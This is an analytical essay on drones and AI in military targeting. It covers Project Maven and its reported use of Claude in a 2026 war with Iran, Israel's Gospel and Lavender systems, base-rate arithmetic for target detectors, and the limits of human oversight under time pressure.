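A drone strike is only as precise as the intelligence behind it, and much of that intelligence came from people on the ground. Along the Afghan-Pakistani border, the CIA reportedly maintained a force of 3,000 ethnic Pashtuns to capture and kill militants and collect information. Pakistani forces also helped identify suspects. In countries without such a network, operators used the same drones and missiles but knew much less about whom they were watching.

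Drones also needed skies with weak air defences. David Deptula, formerly the US Air Force's intelligence chief, said that in a high-threat environment some of them would "start falling from the sky like rain". In 1995 Serbian gunners used fairly unsophisticated anti-aircraft guns to shoot down two of the first three Predators the United States sent abroad. The drones' record for accuracy therefore came from lightly defended skies, and it is little evidence of how they would perform against an enemy with air defences.

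### What low risk did to the number of strikes

Zenko argued that leaders had become much more willing to use lethal force because drones put no American pilots in danger. George W. Bush had authorised about 50 targeted killings outside battlefields, more than any earlier president, and Barack Obama had authorised about 350 by the time of the report. Drones carried out more than 95 percent of these attacks after September 11. It is hard to believe that presidents would have approved close to 400 raids if sending soldiers had been the only option.

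But low risk to pilots cannot explain why the number of strikes rose when it did, because American pilots were as safe in 2004 as in 2010. According to the New America Foundation, whose counts the report reproduces, there were 10 strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2007, 36 in 2008, 122 in 2010 and 46 in 2012. Policy changed over those years. In 2008 Bush authorised "signature strikes", which target unidentified people whose behaviour and associates resemble those of militants, and Obama later extended the practice to Yemen. Low risk made frequent strikes politically possible, and presidents decided how many to order.

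Precision helps little when people disagree about who the victims were. For Pakistan, the New America Foundation counted 2,572 deaths, including 175 civilians, while the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 3,019, including 681 civilians. The totals differ by about a sixth, but the Bureau's civilian count is almost four times the Foundation's. Zenko quotes a report that the United States in effect counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence later proved him innocent. Under that rule, officials can report very few civilian deaths even if their weapons are no more accurate.

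These facts also weaken Beard's prediction that drones would make war more transparent. The drones did record their strikes, but a video puts pressure on a government only if someone outside the government can see it. CIA strikes were officially secret. The Senate intelligence committee met every month to review CIA strike records, but in almost ten years no congressional committee had held a hearing on killings outside battlefields.

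In 2013 several American officials said they had no plans for drones that could kill autonomously. Zenko still expected drones to gain autonomy gradually, because the human being was their "most limiting and costly factor". He recommended that an accountable person authorise every targeted killing outside a battlefield, though he accepted that drones might need to respond automatically to anti-aircraft fire.

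### From too much video to Project Maven

There were already clearly too few people to watch the video. Fifty drones filming around the clock produce 1,200 hours of video a day. If each analyst watches one screen for an eight-hour shift, an armed force needs 150 analysts a day just to watch it, and more to compare it with other intelligence. The problem is older than drones. After the Al Firdos bombing, an American official said the military received more intelligence than it had time to look at.

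Beard thought the solution was mainly organisational. Military hierarchies tend to collect too much information at some levels and leave too little at others, so he favoured networks that let junior commanders get video directly. American ground troops in Iraq and Afghanistan were already downloading live drone video to laptops. This helped a patrol that wanted to see around the next corner, but not an intelligence staff with more video than it could watch.

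In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary who had worried about rivals going "to Terminators", set up Project Maven to bring machine learning into this work. He argued in a memo that the Pentagon needed AI to stay ahead of increasingly capable competitors. The project's first task was to help analysts with drone video from the campaign against Islamic State, which had no comparable technology. The United States had collected more video than it could use, which was a more immediate problem than competition with other states.

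Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir soon became the main contractor, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The project grew beyond video. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, combines many kinds of intelligence and helps staff plan attacks. NDTV reports that American forces first used an early version against the militant group al-Shabaab in Somalia. They later used Maven in a civilian rescue operation in Afghanistan in 2021 and to plan strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. NATO bought the system in 2025.

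Mistakes became more serious when software moved from sorting video to planning attacks. If software marks a tractor as a missile launcher in a video, an analyst may lose a few seconds checking it. If the same error goes onto a list of targets and nobody catches it, the military may strike a farmer.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Software that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong about most of the targets it proposes. Suppose a force searches an area containing 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. Its detector finds 95 percent of the targets and wrongly flags only 2 percent of everything else. It would then flag 95 real targets and 198 other objects.

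| | Real targets | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| **Not flagged** | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector classifies about 98 percent of the objects correctly, but only 95 of the 293 objects it flags, or about 32 percent, are real targets. The other 198 are false alarms. Non-targets are so much more common than targets that the 2 percent of them flagged by mistake outnumber the 95 percent of targets flagged correctly. Statisticians call the share of real targets among all the objects in the area the base rate, and people who judge a detector by its accuracy alone often forget it.

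The probability that a flagged object is a real target is *bd* / (*bd* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the base rate, *d* is the share of real targets that the detector finds and *f* is the share of other objects that it wrongly flags. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were real targets instead of 100, about 84 percent of the objects flagged by the same detector would be real targets.

The base rate also falls as a campaign succeeds. Suppose the force destroys 80 of the 100 targets and then searches again. The detector should find 19 of the remaining 20, but it still produces 198 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its flags are correct. The software is as good as it was on the first day, but if commanders want a steady supply of new targets every day, they need it to perform better as the war goes on.

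A force can use a stricter setting on the detector. Suppose this setting finds 70 of the original 100 targets and wrongly flags only 0.2 percent of the other objects. With 70 correct flags and about 20 false ones, 78 percent of the flags are right, but the detector misses 30 targets instead of 5. A commander who fears that one of those 30 is a missile launcher aimed at his own troops may well choose the looser setting.

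The better remedy is to have people check each flag. If reviewers approve 95 percent of the real targets and reject 90 percent of the false alarms, about 90 real targets and 20 false ones remain, so 82 percent of the approved flags are correct. This works only if the reviewers have enough time and can draw on information that the software did not use. A reviewer who consults the same faulty database will tend to approve the same mistakes.

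### Israel's target-recommendation systems

The Israeli military has described Gospel, the system it has used in Gaza to propose buildings as targets, as a tool that quickly produces recommendations for a human analyst. In 2023 Aviv Kochavi, the military's former chief of staff, said Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas its new technology produced 100 in a day. Those figures measure how quickly the system proposed targets, but not how many of the targets were good ones.

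Much less is certain about Lavender, which ranks people. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army began to rely on it after checking several hundred of the names and finding about 90 percent correct.

If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Even a false-alarm rate below 1 percent could produce that many errors if the software screened half a million men. The check also reportedly measured whether a person belonged to an armed group, not whether a strike on him at home, with his family present, would be lawful.

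The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. Both accounts could be partly true, since a database with a score for each person becomes a target list if officers treat high scores as sufficient reason to attack. Whether they did so is the most important point in dispute, and the evidence consists of anonymous officers' testimony and official denials.

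### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System had its largest known test in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources to locate enemy positions. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* puts the number of other data feeds at more than 150.

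Maven also reportedly used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the Washington Post reported that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian also reported that Maven recommended weapons for each target and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. If so, automation had reached legal review, where Beard had expected more information to give human lawyers more influence.

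The number of strikes is fairly well documented, although the figures come from the government that carried them out. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to US Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That is consistent with CSIS's independent estimate of 300 to 500 a day after the first three weeks, reported by Al-Monitor (2026).

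How much of this was due to Maven is unclear. According to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the system, predicted that people would remember the war as the first large combat operation that AI really drove. Palantir and the Pentagon both declined to comment when Al-Monitor asked about Maven's performance. The article says it can be assumed that Maven played a central role, given the pace of the strikes.

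That assumption is reasonable but not very strong. The United States had been watching Iran for decades and surely entered the war with long lists of military sites. It also had many aircraft and missiles. One would expect a high number of strikes whether Maven had found most of the targets or had mainly helped staff sort and assign targets the military already knew about. The number of new targets Maven found, and the share of its suggestions that officers rejected, would be far better evidence.

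Accounts of the human role are also vague. Central Command spokesman Timothy Hawkins said AI helps soldiers "make smarter decisions faster", and NDTV reports that people still made the final decision to fire. Analysts quoted by NDTV worry that tools like Maven leave people very little time to check the software's output. Both claims can be true, because a person can approve every strike and still have no real opportunity to discover that one is a mistake.

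RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that reports about Claude and Maven quickly led people to compare the war with Israel's use of AI in Gaza. The comparison is fair with regard to how fast software can propose targets. But an air-defence radar emits signals and looks like a radar from above, whereas software has to infer membership of an armed group from calls, contacts and movements. The 13,000 targets in Iran included about 1,500 air-defence targets, and a detector would probably make fewer mistakes about those than about people.

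The White House said all the targets were legitimate. The New York Times and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian facilities, and critics argued that relying too much on AI had led to targeting errors and unnecessary deaths. The destruction is much better established than its cause. Armies bombed the wrong buildings long before they had AI, often because their records were wrong.

### Hitting the chosen point and choosing the right one

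A precise weapon lands close to where its operators aimed it, but an attack succeeds only if they also aimed at the right point. Suppose a bomb has a 90 percent chance of hitting its aim point, and there is a 70 percent chance that the aim point is an enemy position. The chance of hitting an enemy position is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent. Raising the bomb's accuracy to 99 percent increases this only to about 69 percent, whereas raising the accuracy of target selection to 90 percent increases it to 81 percent.

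Without better intelligence, the more accurate bomb also hits more wrong targets. The share of attacks that accurately strike something other than an enemy position rises from 27 percent with the original figures to almost 30 percent.

The clearest historical case is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war. On May 7, 1999, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the building. The bombs hit the coordinates the crew had been given, but the CIA had supplied those coordinates in the mistaken belief that they belonged to a Yugoslav arms agency.

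American officials later found two basic errors. The technique for locating the arms agency was badly flawed, and the databases lacked the embassy's correct address. The review meant to catch such mistakes failed because the reviewers relied on the outdated databases. More reviewers with the same records would probably not have helped, but someone who had recently visited the embassy could have stopped the attack.

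Beard concluded that keeping databases accurate had become part of an attacker's legal duty to take precautions. If a bomb hits its stored coordinates and those coordinates are wrong, the force that relied on them cannot call the error a technical malfunction.

On the first day of the war with Iran, a strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab killed at least 175 civilians, most of them children, according to Rudaw. The building had previously been part of a military complex, Al-Monitor reports. The United States at first denied involvement. In March the New York Times reported that a leaked Central Command investigation suggested the strike was probably a mistake caused by outdated target data.

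Rudaw reports that the outdated data was in the Maven system, but it is a second-hand source for the investigation, and Maven's part in the strike remains unconfirmed. The school may have been on an old target list that no AI had produced, or Maven may have passed on the old record faster than people could check it. In either case, a more accurate missile would not have saved the children, but a recent picture of the building might have if someone with the authority to stop the strike had looked at it.

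Beard (2014) examined weapons that can find and kill enemies on their own in *Autonomous Weapons and Human Responsibilities*. He argued that human judgment is the central legal requirement for holding states accountable for what these weapons do, above all under the rules that protect civilians. His earlier case for drones also relied on human judgment. The drone over Kabul in 2001 supplied the pictures, but lawyers had to look at the situation and object. If software chooses the target, compares it with the records and assesses the legal grounds, a commander may exercise less judgment than those lawyers did, even with more information.

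## Speed: when human decision time runs out

Speed is the most persuasive reason for letting machines decide. A ship's crew may have less than half a minute to respond to an incoming missile. In contrast, lawyers had time to raise concerns about a drone strike in Kabul in 2001, because the suspected Taliban leader was driving away and not attacking anyone.

The argument from speed makes three claims: machines react faster than people, the faster side wins, and militaries must therefore remove people from decisions to attack. Each claim can be true while the next is false. A computer may fire sooner than a pilot could in a war whose outcome depends on fuel supplies, and a force can act faster than its enemy while its officers still approve every attack.

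Few people doubt that a computer can react faster than a pilot. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, a September 2026 commentary, describes simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which AI agents flew F-16s through manoeuvres that a human pilot's body could not withstand. However, a simulation can spare software much of the work of interpreting imperfect sensors.

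### A missile at 25 kilometres

The curve of the Earth hides a wave-skimming missile from a ship until the missile is close. A ship's radar 16 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at a height of 4 metres when it is about 25 kilometres away. If the missile flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, it reaches the ship about 83 seconds later. At 1,000 metres a second, it arrives in 25 seconds.

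The crew can spend only part of that time deciding. Suppose the ship needs 8 seconds to detect and identify the missile and 2 seconds to launch an interceptor, and the captain wants to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away. An interceptor that averages 1,000 metres a second takes 5 seconds to cover that distance. The table shows how much time these invented figures leave for a decision.

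| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| **Time to fly from 25 km to 5 km** | 67 s | 20 s |
| **Detection and identification** | −8 s | −8 s |
| **Launch and interceptor's flight** | −7 s | −7 s |
| **Left for the decision** | 52 s | 5 s |

In general, the time left to decide is (*R* − *r*)/*v* − *s* − *r*/*u*, where *R* is the distance at which the radar sees the missile, *r* the distance at which the interceptor must hit it, *v* the missile's speed, *u* the interceptor's speed, and *s* the time for detection, identification and launch. The faster missile is about three times as fast, but it cuts the decision time by nine-tenths because the ship's equipment takes just as long. If four such missiles arrive together, a crew that considers them one by one has little more than a second for each.

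The captain may also want time for a second interceptor if the first one misses. Suppose it takes 2 seconds to notice the miss, 2 to launch again and 5 for the flight. Against the slower missile, the crew still has about 40 seconds to decide on the first shot. Against the faster one, the first interceptor would have to leave the ship 3 seconds before the radar detected the missile. Automation can't solve that problem, so the ship must either fire two interceptors at once or detect the missile from further away.

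Detecting a missile from further away also gives people more time. If a helicopter spots the faster missile at 50 kilometres and warns the ship, the crew has 30 seconds to decide instead of 5. A navy can therefore use better sensors to gain decision time, as well as automation to save it. But a ship that has only 5 seconds may well be lost if an officer must approve every shot, so all three claims are nearly true in that case.

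### How automatic defences are limited and supervised

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence, has even less time. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* puts the gun's range at a couple of miles and the speed of the missiles it may face at half a mile to a mile a second. So a missile is within reach for only two to four seconds before it hits. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages missiles and fast aircraft, then checks whether it has destroyed them.

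The gun's short range also limits the harm it can do by mistake. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses the term "damage potential" for the harm an autonomous system could do before a person can correct it, which depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. In the paper's most extreme case, a weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Phalanx, which fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, would run out after about 21 seconds. That is long enough to destroy a friendly aircraft, but only one very close to the ship.

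The Navy has kept a person in control against slower threats. An older U.S. Navy description of Phalanx includes a "man-in-the-loop" system for small boats, helicopters and small aircraft. A boat travelling at 40 knots takes more than two and a half minutes to cover two miles, so an operator has more time to judge whether it is a threat or a fishing boat.

Aegis, which controls a warship's longer-range missiles, covers far more sky, so officers must specify in advance which contacts it may attack, for example by their speed, height and heading. They also choose whether it fires automatically or waits for approval. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, lists Aegis, Phalanx and the Patriot air-defence system among weapons that can attack under defined conditions without a person firing each shot.

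Israel's Iron Dome has the narrower task of stopping rockets and similar weapons in flight. Its software predicts where each rocket will land, so the crew can save interceptors for those heading towards people or important sites. Public accounts generally describe soldiers authorising interceptor launches, though they have only seconds to do so. Very few harmless objects fly like an artillery rocket, so identification is much easier than it is for a weapon that targets people or vehicles.

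People make the most important decision about these defences before an attack begins. An officer who turns on automatic fire in an empty stretch of ocean has considered whether airliners might pass overhead. Once a missile appears, the officer may have time to press a stop button but not to investigate. Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, describes the system's human override as "man-in-the-loop", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The usual term for a person who can only interrupt automatic fire is "on the loop".

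How much that person contributes depends heavily on training. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, spent 35 years working on Patriot, an air defence system that shot down allied aircraft in 2003. He wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Breaking Defense quotes him on what it calls the "illusion of human judgment". *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently because their doctrine, training and certification differ.

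Requiring a person to decide on every shot does not guarantee a better decision. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Navy's investigation supports at least the narrower claim that the ship's data showed the plane climbing while crew members were reporting that it was descending.

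### When the enemy's pace sets the deadline

The speed of an incoming missile determines when a ship must fire. For an attacker, the deadline more often depends on how quickly the enemy acts, or how quickly a commander fears the enemy will act. An attacker has little time to hit a truck that launches a rocket and drives away five minutes later, but can wait until the next day to strike a bridge.

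Even when speed matters, a force can usually save most of the time without removing the person who decides. Suppose a staff takes six hours to find a target, check it and prepare a strike, and the commander takes five minutes to approve it. If software cuts the staff's work to ten minutes, the total falls from 365 minutes to 15. Removing the commander would save only five more. Kahn and colleagues report that in the war with Iran, Maven gave commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days.

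The commander's five minutes were about 1 percent of the original process but are a third of the new one. As a force automates more of the other steps, its human decisions look more like the cause of delay to an impatient superior, even though they take no longer than before.

Whether the faster side wins also depends on how good its decisions are. Robert Work worried about enemy machines that would decide faster but badly. Suppose one headquarters makes six decisions an hour and gets 70 percent of them right, while a slower one makes four and gets 90 percent right. The fast headquarters makes 4.2 right decisions and 1.8 wrong ones an hour, and the slow one makes 3.6 and 0.4. The fast headquarters does better if wrong decisions do no harm, but if each wrong decision cancels out a right one, the slow headquarters does better, with a net 3.2 right decisions an hour against 2.4.

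The two are equal when the harm from a mistake is about 43 percent of the benefit from a right decision. Wasting a cheap drone on a decoy probably does less harm than that, and bombing an ally's headquarters does far more. The example understates the value of speed, because a right decision that comes too late may be worth nothing. In a close fight between tanks, the delay could easily matter more than a difference in accuracy.

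Commanders sometimes create the hurry themselves. Early reports claimed that Israeli officers had only seconds to check each person whom Lavender proposed as a target. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the way Israel used the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If officers did check names in seconds, they could have taken longer, because a man asleep at home will usually still be there after someone has spent ten minutes on his file.

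Fighter pilots may be more truly short of time. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers a pilot who supervises drones while flying in combat. If a drone sends the pilot a list of targets that includes a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as an enemy, the pilot could miss the error in the rush. A pilot with no time to check the list is a poor safeguard, but removing the pilot would not correct the tag. Giving the drone a narrower task may be a better remedy.

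### An arms race in speed

Scharre calls the wider danger an "arms race in speed". Each side speeds up its decisions because it fears the other will do so first. As in the earlier two-state game, both can end up worse off, here because they have less time to think. Such a race does not require unusual growth in military spending, so Scharre can worry about it and still consistently deny that there is an AI arms race in the traditional sense.

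American leaders talk as though speed were valuable in itself. In January 2026, days after the Pentagon released a new AI strategy, Hegseth praised Elon Musk's approach to engineering and told an audience at SpaceX to "accelerate like hell", the Lowy Institute reports. Much of this was about buying and adopting technology faster, which doesn't necessarily shorten decisions in combat. The Pentagon's targeting principles of April 2026 are more direct evidence, because they appeal to the speed of future warfare.

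Scharre compares this competition with automated trading, where firms have spent heavily to act a fraction of a second before their rivals. Such systems can go wrong together, as they did in American markets on May 6, 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large companies' shares, fell nearly 1,000 points and recovered so quickly that it ended the day down only 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The staffs of the two main US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, give the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

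The May 6 flash crash began when a firm set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm used a program that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when fast trading programs pass the same contracts back and forth. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, the program increases its sales from 900 to 1,800, even if prices are collapsing.

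The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 in the afternoon, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The firm's program kept selling as prices rose, until 2:51.

This could happen without any program malfunctioning. The regulators blamed much of it on the interaction between automated selling programs and other trading algorithms, in a list of lessons reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010). An engineer who tested the selling program alone, in a calm market, might have found nothing wrong with it.

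The cause of the crash is less certain than the sequence of events. The regulators found no market manipulation, according to a New York Times report quoted in *What Caused Flash Crash* (Drum, 2010). In 2015, however, US prosecutors accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with orders he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to this kind of deception. If his orders did contribute, the crash is a closer parallel to war, where an enemy would also try to trigger reactions from a rival's software.

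### What an exchange can do and a battlefield cannot

The safeguard that stopped E-Mini trading is a form of circuit breaker, a rule that pauses a market when prices move too far or too fast. The pause lasted five seconds, too short for people to work out what was happening, so it probably helped by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another and giving new buyers a chance to enter. It covered only one market, though, and a second crisis developed in individual shares. Later that month the chair of the SEC described work with the exchanges to pause trading in individual stocks whose prices moved beyond a set limit.

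An exchange can stop all its traders at once because every trade passes through its system, and traders accept its rules in order to use it. After the flash crash, exchanges also cancelled many of the trades made at absurd prices. Two navies share no system that could stop the weapons on both sides. Either can order its own weapons to stop, but a fleet that stops alone may lose ships while it waits, and those losses can't be reversed.

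A military can still build limits into its weapons, such as a timer that makes a drone return to base or a boundary the drone may not cross. These limits reduce the damage one weapon can do by mistake, but they don't stop the other side's weapons from responding. A commander who expects an attack also has a reason to loosen the limits. Rivals could also agree on shared limits in advance, if they could find a way to check that each side was following them.

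### How automated forces could escalate

Suppose two rival navies send armed, uncrewed boats to patrol the same strait. Both navies have programmed their boats to answer any attack ten seconds later with one and a half times as much fire, in the hope that the other side will back down. One boat's software misclassifies a harmless signal as an attack, and the boat fires one shot. The sixth response, one minute later, is about 11 times the size of that shot, and the twelfth, after two minutes, is about 130 times its size.

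If an officer ashore needs three minutes to receive and understand a report, the boats may have used up their ammunition by then. The officer will see only that the enemy is firing heavily, and may send aircraft in response to what began as an error. If a person had taken ten minutes to approve each response, the exchange would have taken two hours to reach the twelfth response. The rule is equally aggressive at either speed, but the slower exchange gives both governments time to telephone each other.

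A navy can't prevent this just by making its own rule moderate. Suppose the first navy answers with only 0.8 times as much fire as it receives, while the second still answers with 1.5 times as much. Over each pair of responses the fire is multiplied by 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, so the exchange still escalates. It dies out only if the product of the two numbers is below 1. Each navy keeps its number secret from the other, so neither can test the combination beforehand.

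Large numbers of identical weapons increase the danger. Scharre points out that a flaw in one autonomous weapon may exist in every other weapon of the same type, so they could all fail at once. A software error could cause weapons to fire in several places at the same moment, whereas a careless human gunner endangers only what is in front of one gun.

No publicly known clash between automated forces has escalated in this way. Real boats might miss, lose contact or run out of targets, and a government that has lost only machines may find it easier to call off the fight than one that has lost sailors. The example shows only that two reasonable-looking sets of rules can produce an exchange that neither side wanted, before anyone with authority knows it has begun.

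### Supervising a machine in a hurry

The usual answer to these dangers is to keep a person in or on the loop, but this works only if the person can recognise bad advice in the time available. Several recent experiments have examined whether time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system that was right 92.3 percent of the time, and then gave a final answer. With 2 seconds, they changed their answers on 17.7 percent of trials, compared with 14.8 percent with 10 seconds.

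The advice raised overall accuracy from 65.3 percent to 78.9 percent, and the gain was larger with 2 seconds of viewing than with 10. But at every speed people with the machine's advice did worse than the machine alone, because they rejected many of its correct answers and accepted many of its wrong ones. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell 44 percent from its initial level with 2 seconds and 31 percent with 10. That difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

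Experts can have similar trouble. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. In about 7 percent of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but under it the experts relied more on the AI and made larger errors. The finding on frequency is weak because 7 percent of 560 estimates is only about 40 cases. Rosbach and colleagues also note that earlier studies disagree, and that some found people rely on automation less under time pressure.

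Kahn and colleagues ran the closest test of soldiers, comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a supposed algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with algorithmic advice, cadets wrongly followed the advice in 3.9 percent of the cases analysed, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Cadets rejected good advice in 44.4 percent, and the public in 45.1 percent.

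The figures for following bad advice look low partly because they include cases where the advice was good. When the researchers looked only at bad advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. The cadets had also been much better at the task during practice, with 77 percent of answers right against the public's 52 percent, which is hardly better than guessing. People who can do a task have less need to trust a machine. The results therefore suggest that training helps, but the published comparison doesn't show the effect of the deadline, because it doesn't separate the 7-second rounds from the 10-second ones.

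People can also trust a machine far too much when nobody is hurrying them. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave 135 people a simulated drone mission. Each person briefly saw eight images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then had to recall, with no time limit, how one of them had been marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time, and accuracy fell from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent.

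A likely reason for the difference is that the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas the drone operators had only an uncertain memory of a briefly shown image. More time to decide can help supervisors who have other evidence to check, but otherwise does little. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which people relied more on AI when they had little time to observe a situation first, and followed it less blindly when they had enough time after receiving its advice.

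None of these participants had to approve hundreds of recommendations a day for months. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation-therapy machine that often stopped with an unexplained error message. Operators became so used to pressing "P" to proceed that one repeatedly gave a patient an overdose. Officers who have approved a thousand good targets may likewise approve the next one out of habit, even if they have plenty of time.

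### What the saved seconds are worth

Many decisions in war gain little from saving a few seconds. A crew facing a missile needs those seconds, and a gunner facing another tank may too, but a general choosing where to attack next week does not. Drones have even reduced the need for haste in some attacks, because a drone that can stay over a house for hours, as in Zenko's examples, lets its operators wait for better information.

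Short delays in approving strikes add up. A commander who spends five minutes on each of 100 strikes spends more than eight hours in total. This is a good reason to train more people to approve strikes, or to let junior officers approve simple cases. It is a weaker reason to remove human approval, especially if the targets are buildings, which can be attacked later.

Time matters most when leaders are trying to avoid a war. In October 1962, John F. Kennedy and his advisers spent six days secretly debating what to do about Soviet missiles in Cuba. Many of them favoured air strikes at first, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade. A system built to respond as fast as possible would have given him an answer on the first day, and that answer might well have been an air strike.

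Michael Horowitz imagines a version of the Cuban missile crisis in which American ships carry autonomous weapons that automatically fire on any Soviet ship that breaks the blockade. The Lowy Institute explains that this could in theory strengthen deterrence, because the Soviet government would know that breaking the blockade meant war and that no American could lose his nerve. But the Soviets would first have to believe that the weapons really worked that way, and they might think the warning was a bluff. The weapons could also fire by accident.

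A threat deters only if the other side has time to understand it and change course. Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba on the evening of October 22, and it took effect on the morning of October 24. During that day and a half, Nikita Khrushchev ordered most of the ships carrying weapons to the island to turn back.

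## Versatility: operating without a link, in numbers and across tasks

Phalanx can react in seconds partly because it is built for one task, shooting at things that approach a ship very fast. It lacks versatility because any other task, such as finding a truck under trees, would require a redesign.

Versatility differs from both endurance and numbers. A drone that can circle for 14 hours but recognises vehicles only in clear weather has high endurance but little versatility, and a thousand such drones would be no better at recognising vehicles in fog.

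A force needs versatility most against an enemy that can change its methods. Suppose a force facing four kinds of threat buys 25 specialised weapons for each, and each weapon stops its own kind of threat 80 percent of the time. If the enemy then attacks with only one kind, 25 weapons stop about 20 attacks while the other 75 sit idle. For the same price, 100 general-purpose weapons that worked only 40 percent of the time would stop about 40. Against such an attack, general-purpose weapons are the better purchase as long as their success rate is more than a quarter of the specialised weapons' rate.

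Specialised weapons are the better choice, however, if the force knows which threat is coming, because 100 weapons designed for that threat would stop 80 attacks. A specialised system such as Iron Dome therefore suits a country that expects rockets.

Most drones are already versatile because their pilots can switch between tasks. A person watching video can look for a tank in the morning and a motorcycle in the afternoon, and can recognise both in the rain. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, describes how Ukrainian units also adapt the aircraft, turning the same small first-person-view (FPV) drone into an attack drone, a bomber, a scout or a radio relay by changing what it carries. Armed forces want versatile software mainly for when a pilot cannot do the job because the radio link has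 failed, there are too many drones to fly, or the task has changed and nobody can send new orders.

### When the radio link fails

A remotely piloted drone needs to receive the pilot's commands and send back video. A jammer drowns out these signals with a stronger one on the same frequencies. According to CSIS, Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's jammers frequently interfere with its own drones.

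Suppose a piloted drone hits its target half the time when its link holds and never when the link fails, while a drone guided by software hits 35 percent of the time in either case. The piloted drone hits more often until jamming breaks 30 percent of the links. Beyond that point the software-guided drone hits more often, even though it is less accurate than a piloted drone with a working link. The enemy largely controls how many links fail, so by improving its jamming it also gives the other side a reason to automate.

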